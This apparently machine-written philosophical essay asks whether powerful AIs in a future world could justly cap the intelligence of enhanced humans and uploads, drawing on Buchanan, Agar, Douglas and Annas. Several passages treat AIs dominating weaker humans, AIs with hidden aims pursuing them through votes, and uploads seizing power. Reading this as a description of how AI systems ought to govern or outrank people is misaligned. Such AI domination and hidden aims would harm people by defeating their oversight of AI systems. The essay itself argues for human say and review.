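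A more convincing view is that those who made the world complicated should help others cope with it. With suitable support, many adults with intellectual disabilities vote, marry and hold jobs. The enhanced could likewise provide short contracts and honest advisers, and take over the decisions of an ordinary person like Ruth only where such help had failed. They might misjudge her interests, since someone far cleverer than Ruth can still know less than she does about what she wants.

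Even if Wikler is right, his argument doesn't support limiting enhancement. If ordinary people aren't intelligent enough to run their own lives, the obvious remedy is to let them become more intelligent. A guardian who kept his ward from a treatment that would restore her competence would be abusing his position.

An AI successor could object that nobody can give informed consent to radical enhancement, since people can't imagine what it would be like. But people can't fully imagine having children either, and we let them decide whether to have them. The objection supports giving people good information and a waiting period more than it supports a ban.

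### Whether successors could have a higher moral status

AIs might also claim authority by arguing that they count for more than humans, as many people think humans count for more than sheep. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues against this possibility in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He takes a person to be a being who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable, and be held accountable. Personhood in this sense is a threshold, so improving a person's reasoning produces an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. This explains why a brilliant judge and a slow-witted clerk have the same basic rights, and it implies that Ruth and the AIs would have the same status at every stage of her development.

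Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, disagrees. He thinks there could be "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ordinary persons. He points out that some thresholds matter only within a limited range. A language school may put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Perhaps all human adults likewise have the same moral status, and a mind far beyond the human range would have a higher one.

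Buchanan also asks how anyone could have more protection than persons if persons are already inviolable. Agar answers with an argument from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. Most people would accept sacrificing a few nuclear plant workers if that were the only way to save a town, so the inviolability of persons has limits. A post-person could be someone whom it would be wrong to sacrifice even to save a town of humans.

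Nobody can say what would qualify a being for this status, and Buchanan considers that a serious weakness. Agar thinks we should expect to be unable to say. If the status depends on a kind of reasoning we can't do, we can't fully understand that reasoning either, because anyone who did would be able to do it. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for example, can work through the main steps of the proof. Agar recommends deferring to sincere minds cleverer than ours, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1.

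In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the possibility of post-persons but rejects Agar's conclusion that creating them would be wrong. Agar fears that ordinary people would become easier to sacrifice, perhaps in lethal experiments to develop medicines for post-persons. He bases this fear partly on the fate of animals such as rhesus monkeys, which are probably worse off because humans exist. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways. They might owe us compensation that left us no worse off. Even without compensation, the value of their lives might outweigh the harm. To support this, Douglas imagines a world of animals without persons, and doubts that adding persons would be wrong merely because it would leave the animals worse off.

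Buchanan's position fits our belief in human equality, but that belief developed in a world where nobody's abilities were far beyond the human range. Agar is right that this experience can't rule out a higher moral status. His view is uncomfortable, however, because people would have to accept a lower rank on the word of minds that would benefit from it. Some philosophers avoid the problem by rejecting levels of moral status. They hold that every being who can feel counts morally, and that differences in treatment should follow from differences in interests.

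Even if the AIs had a higher status, it would at most give them priority when someone had to be sacrificed or rescued. It would not entitle them to run Ruth's life. Hospitals treat the most urgent patients first, but those patients don't get to make decisions for the others. Humans control how sheep live partly because sheep, unlike Ruth, can't decide that for themselves.

A cap would also give the AIs a conflict of interest. Douglas points out that people who became post-persons might benefit because they would be harder to sacrifice. If he is right, AIs that blocked human enhancement would be keeping humans in the group that may be sacrificed for AIs. Agar recommends deference only to sincere judges, and people would have good reason to question the sincerity of AIs with so much to gain.

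### Reasons based on harm

If successors' superior ability gives them no authority over Ruth's own good, they can justify a cap on enhancement only as protection for other people. Douglas (2015) thinks, in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, that harm provides a stronger case against enhancement than the reasons critics usually give, though not an obviously decisive one. Some harms come from an enhancement working as intended. The US Air Force has approved modafinil, a drug that may help tired pilots stay alert. If it makes them better at fighting, they will probably do more harm to the people they fight.

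The most dramatic danger is that an upload might seize power. If Ruth could think much faster than everyone else and redesign herself, she might outmaneuver any institution that tried to restrain her. She might also change her values by mistake, or power might corrupt her. Starting out human would not make her safe. Drugs and lack of sleep can noticeably change a person's judgment, and small errors in a brain model might leave an upload permanently as if drunk.

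But a faithful upload would be weak at first. It would need about 20,000 chips, which at $2 an hour each would cost about $40,000 an hour. A detailed model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, so at ten times human speed it would have 10 millionths of a second for each update, but the calculations alone would take about 11. Such an upload might therefore reach five times human speed, while AIs did the same work faster and far more cheaply. Ruth would become a serious threat only after extensively redesigning herself, and by then an AI with the same power would be just as threatening.

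An enhancement race could also put bystanders at risk. In *Enhancement and obsolescence* (2015), Sparrow imagines bodies and brains going out of date as quickly as phones and cameras do now. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* cites the writers Francis Fukuyama and Bill McKibben for the related worry that people will try to out-enhance one another. Competitors might skip safety tests to save time. Suppose 100 groups each release an untested upgrade with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, even though each upgrade is 99 percent safe on its own.

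That is a strong reason to require tests but a weak one to cap humans alone. If the AIs went on racing one another, a human cap would only hold back the competitors who were already behind. Requiring everyone to complete the same tests would remove the advantage of skipping them and let everyone keep improving.

Enhanced people might also dominate unenhanced people. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) predicts that posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior, even as fit for slavery or slaughter. It adds that ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans first. Ronald Bailey replies in *The New Atlantis* (2011) that existing political institutions can allow enhanced and unenhanced people to live together in peace.

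Bailey's reply is reasonable for moderate differences. Courts and police already protect physically weak people from strong ones. But this works only while no group is powerful enough to ignore the courts, and in Ruth's world the AIs already are. Keeping humans weak would not free them from domination, and it might leave no one able to stand up to the AIs. If the holdouts still fear Ruth more than the AIs and want protection from her, limits on who may control weapons, courts and data centers would address that fear more directly than a limit on how well she may think.

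An upload could also use copies of herself to outvote her community and drain its common fund. Rules about votes, shares and the number of copies can deal with this without limiting anyone's intelligence, because even a brilliant mind adds only one person to the community if it never copies itself.

### Limits that humans have proposed for themselves

Annas and colleagues wanted to prevent posthumans from existing. They drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species that would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with intentional, inheritable genetic changes. The convention would allow no reservations and would make starting either kind of pregnancy an international crime. They compared changes that could alter the essence of humanity to crimes against humanity, and called the unaccountable genetic engineer a potential bioterrorist.

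Annas and colleagues also objected to who would be making the decision. Altering the species affects everyone, so they thought only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide it, and the United Nations was the only current candidate. They wanted proponents to have to show that the benefits were likely to outweigh the harms. Outlawing the procedures would put that burden on proponents, who would first have to get the law changed. Annas and colleagues accepted that there could be exceptions. For instance, cloning might save humanity from extinction if a catastrophe made everyone sterile.

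Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, summarize the bioethicist Eric Juengst's objection to banning changes to the human species. Juengst argues that species change with every birth and death, so nobody can keep one as it is. A strict ban would cover almost everything people do and, taken literally, would require everyone to reproduce by cloning. A ban limited to changes in the traits that define our species would permit most genetic enhancement and even cloning.

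Juengst's objection works against the treaty's stated purpose but not against its articles, which clearly name particular procedures. The articles, however, go well beyond that purpose. They would forbid parents from removing a single disease gene from their descendants, though this would hardly create a new species. Annas and colleagues' better argument for such a broad ban is that the first attempts would be dangerous experiments on children. That argument would weaken as the procedures became safer.

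Governments have found it hard to agree even on narrower limits. France and Germany proposed a treaty against human cloning, but by November 2003 the talks had made no substantive progress in two years. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), a UN committee then voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to suspend them until late 2005. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) nevertheless counts more than 50 nations whose laws or regulations restrict heritable genetic changes, including 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty. *The principle of genomic liberty*, by contrast, proposes that the law should protect parents' freedom to use genetic engineering for their future children.

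Some people who fear advanced AI want to limit research on brain emulation, although they think a finished emulation could be very valuable. It would begin with human values, and might improve itself and help people keep AI under control. But researchers would first have to produce partial emulations, such as models of particular circuits or of how neurons learn, and AI developers could use these to build more powerful systems that were not human. On this argument, completing the work would be good, but getting anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the way would be bad, and a typical research program is much more likely to end up there. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because the project would take many years, and over that time staff would probably leave and ideas would probably leak.

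The danger that emulation research would speed up AI may be small. AI seems to have borrowed little from neuroscience so far, and by one rough estimate, spending an extra $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Some emulation research may also be safe, such as mapping which neurons connect to which, because such a map does not show how neurons learn.

This reason for restraint would also expire, because it applies only while AI developers have something important to learn from brains, and in Ruth's world the AIs overtook people long ago. Anyone who had banned emulation research because it might speed up AI would then have to lift the ban or find another reason for it.

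### What a cap could limit

Bostrom and Savulescu suggest that ethical judgments may have to depend on which ability an enhancement improves, who can get it, who decides and how it affects others, rather than on whether it counts as an enhancement. The same is true of limits on enhancement, since a limit that prevents one harm may not prevent another.

| Cap on | What it would restrict | Harm it best addresses | Main weakness |
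|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | How well a mind can reason and learn | A general advantage over everyone else | Blocks harmless understanding along with dangerous skills |
| Speed | How fast a mind runs compared with a human brain | Events that move too quickly for institutions to respond | Many slow copies can do much of the work of one fast mind |
| Copying | How many copies a mind may make | Swamped elections and shared funds | Doesn't restrain a single powerful mind |
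| Resources | How much computing power, energy or matter a mind may use | Shortages and large concentrations of power | May leave people too little to upload or improve at all |
| Dangerous capabilities | Particular skills or tools, such as those for making pathogens | The specific harm that people fear | Useful and dangerous skills often come together |

A speed cap could be useful without restricting an upload very much. At a thousand times human speed, Ruth would experience almost three years between noon one day and noon the next. If she began to do something dangerous, even a court that met the same afternoon would be months late by her clock. Slowing her down would give others time to respond, and she could still have any thought she liked. A cap on intelligence is more intrusive because it would put some thoughts permanently out of her reach.

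A cap on dangerous capabilities addresses the harm most directly, but it is hard to write. A biologist who understands viruses well enough to stop an epidemic may also know how to start one. It is often better to control the materials and equipment people need to act on such knowledge, as governments already do with explosives. This leaves Ruth free to study chemistry while preventing her from stockpiling nerve gas.

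### Conditions for a just cap

A cap has to meet six conditions if its purpose is to protect others from people who otherwise have a right to change themselves.

- There must be evidence of a serious risk to others. The AIs' confidence in their own wisdom isn't enough, because greater ability does not give them authority.
- The cap must be the least restrictive measure that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If a speed limit would do, a limit on intelligence would take away freedom for no benefit.
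- It must apply equally to AIs of equal power, since they could do the same harm.
- Humans must have a real say in setting it, because the AIs have an interest in the result.
- Somebody independent must review it regularly, since both the risks and the ways of managing them will change.
- It must have an end date, after which it lapses unless its supporters make the case for it again.

How much evidence is needed to justify a cap depends on how much harm the cap might prevent and how much it might cause. Suppose that unrestricted uploading carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill a million people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year. A cap that prevented the accident might delay uploading for 10,000 patients, 100 of whom would die that year while waiting. If uploading would have saved them, the cap would prevent 1,000 deaths on average and cause 100. If better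 research then showed that the chance was only 1 in 20,000, the cap would prevent 50 deaths on average and still cause 100. A limit that was right when the AIs adopted it would then be wrong, so it needs to be reviewed.

Annas and colleagues would put the burden of proof on those who want to change the species. This makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible. But a complete ban can make the burden impossible to meet, because it forbids the work that would show whether a procedure is safe. A fair rule would allow supervised trials.

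In 2002, a panel of the US National Research Council recommended a legal ban on human cloning, with a review of the scientific and medical evidence within five years, according to Annas and colleagues, who quote the recommendation. The panel would reconsider the ban only if a new review found cloning likely to be safe and effective, and if a broad national discussion suggested that people wanted to reconsider it. This is a good model for a review, but the ban would continue indefinitely if nobody acted. With an end date, those who want to keep a restriction have to act to renew it.

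Giving humans a real say may be the hardest part. If the AIs let people speak and then did what they had already decided, their power would be just as arbitrary, in Pettit's sense. People would need some power to change or block the result. They might also be unable to follow the evidence if it depended on reasoning far beyond them. They could choose their own AI advisers, ideally ones built by rivals of the AIs proposing the cap, or send enhanced representatives such as Ruth. These arrangements would be imperfect, but people already use expert witnesses and elected representatives to judge things that most of them don't understand.

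### A permanent ceiling and a temporary license

A law could forbid any human or human-derived mind from ever becoming more intelligent than the cleverest person alive when the law passed. Most people could still improve a great deal. A dull student could become a gifted one, and everyone could stay healthy for centuries if the law did not limit healthspan.

The ceiling still fails all six conditions. There is little evidence of serious risk just above it, because a person slightly cleverer than today's best mathematician would pose no threat to AIs far ahead of both. Less restrictive measures, such as rules about weapons and copying, would deal with most of the danger. The AIs wrote the law without human agreement and exempted themselves from it, and it has no provision for review and no end date.

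Supporters of a limit at the top of the present human range might say that a simple, permanent limit is easier to enforce than complicated rules, and that small steps beyond it would eventually lead to a dangerous mind. Those are reasons to have a limit, but not to set it there. A much higher limit could prevent the same dangerous mind while allowing much more development.

The ceiling would also shield the arguments for it from criticism. Suppose the AIs say that only a much more intelligent mind could understand why the ceiling is necessary. Humans could check this only by becoming more intelligent, which the law forbids. Future generations would have to obey the law without ever learning whether it was justified.

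A temporary license for self-modifying uploads is easier to defend. Suppose accidents have shown that some fast uploads become unstable when they alter their own motives. For the next five years, any mind above a certain level of power, including an AI, would need a license before making a major change to its motives or increasing its speed more than tenfold. A panel of humans and AIs would test each proposed change in isolation, publish its reasons and hear appeals.

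Under this scheme, Ruth could repair her memory without asking anyone. If she wanted to replace her sense of guilt while running a thousand times faster than a human brain, she would need a license. The panel could first let her make the change at normal speed and observe her for a few months. This would protect others without permanently ruling out any change she might want to make to herself.

A license can turn into a ban if officials never grant it, so the panel would need deadlines for its decisions and standards that applicants could meet. If Ruth, as an upload, ran at a thousand times human speed, a thirty-day wait would last more than 80 years for her, so she should be able to slow down or pause until the panel decides. Testing the new motives in a trial copy might also create a conscious being whom it would be wrong to delete afterwards. The panel would have to use tests that didn't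 create such a being, or treat any copy it did create as a person.

The scheme as written meets the conditions, but whether it is just also depends on how the panel runs it. If the AIs renewed the license every five years without new evidence, or approved every AI and rejected every upload, the scheme would gradually become, in effect, the permanent ceiling.

### Whether the same rule applies in both directions

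Many people think humans are justified in restraining AIs for safety, by testing them, denying them access to weapons or switching them off. If the justification is danger to others, AIs could also use it to restrain dangerous humans.

If an AI has no experiences or interests of its own, restricting it wrongs nobody, whereas restricting Ruth overrides a person's choices. But someone who accepts that the AI beside Ruth is conscious and has plans of its own can't rely on this difference.

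The timing of a restriction can also matter. An AI that blocks Ruth's upgrade frustrates a plan she already has, while engineers who decide not to give a new AI a dangerous ability don't frustrate anyone's existing plans. But this distinction between design and later control doesn't separate humans from AIs, since parents who edit an embryo are also making design decisions, and humans who restrict a running AI may be frustrating its plans.

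Well-understood AIs might reasonably be more cautious about a new upload than about one another, because engineers can test an AI and inspect its workings in ways that nobody can yet match with a living brain. People might say they have more reason to trust minds that began as human, since we know roughly what humans want, while an AI that has always behaved well may have aims that nobody has discovered. That is a good reason for caution about AIs, but the human motives we know include ambition and revenge.

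The balance of power is a better reason to treat human limits on AIs differently from AI limits on humans. Humans who restrain AIs far stronger than themselves are trying to avoid domination, like a villager who bolts her door against an army. AIs that restrain much weaker humans are usually more like an army that disarms a village. Both can say they are acting for safety, but the army may be making its domination permanent. The stronger party therefore has to provide better evidence that the weaker one really threatens it.

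AIs could still have good reason to restrain humans who threatened other humans. If an upload planned to enslave a village of holdouts, an AI that stopped her would be doing what we expect of the police, even if the AI itself was in no danger. But the right to stop her would not give the AI a right to forbid every other upload from studying mathematics.

The same principle applies to humans and AIs, though in practice it will often permit different restrictions on each. If people who reject a permanent limit on human enhancement insist on controlling every AI forever, including conscious ones and regardless of the evidence, they will have no principled objection when stronger AIs do the same to them. They can consistently demand strict limits on AIs whose motives nobody understands, provided they would relax those limits as the evidence improved.

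Once AIs have interests that matter morally, they should have some say in the limits that humans place on them. Giving them a vote immediately might be reckless, because an AI with hidden aims would use its vote to pursue those aims. It would be safer to start with an independent hearing and give the AIs more influence as people found ways to check their sincerity. If AIs had equally good grounds for distrusting uploads, humans would likewise have to accept starting with a hearing instead of a vote.

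### A cap on human-derived minds alone

Suppose the AIs cap the intelligence of uploads and enhanced humans, but not their own. Ruth works beside an AI that has the same abilities, organization and experiences as she does. An inspector couldn't tell which of them is over the limit by examining their minds, so he would have to find out which one used to be a schoolteacher.

The AIs may previously have rejected humanity's claim because they thought no difference remained between posthumans and themselves. If so, capping Ruth's intelligence is inconsistent, because the cap relies on the difference they denied. If her origin is irrelevant to whether she gets a share of humanity's claim, it should also be irrelevant to how intelligent she may become.

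The AIs could answer that human origins are evidence of a hidden danger. Evolution gave people desires for status and revenge, and some of these might survive centuries of redesign. But if Ruth still has such desires and the AI doesn't, the two are not alike. The AIs should then restrict any powerful mind with dangerous desires, including an AI that acquired them from human writing. If Ruth and the AI are alike, her origins are no evidence that she is more dangerous.

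A person's past can also restrict her directly if she made a promise. Suppose humanity accepted a tenth of all resources in return for promising that no upload would exceed a certain level of intelligence. If Ruth freely agreed to this and took her share, the AIs could hold her to it, even though the AI beside her had promised nothing. It would be harder to justify holding her great-grandchildren to it, and they should at least be able to give up their share and leave the agreement.

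This would be a special obligation, like a debt. But to enforce it, the AIs would have to accept that two minds that are alike today can have different obligations because of their pasts. They then couldn't reject humanity's special claims merely because those claims also depend on history.
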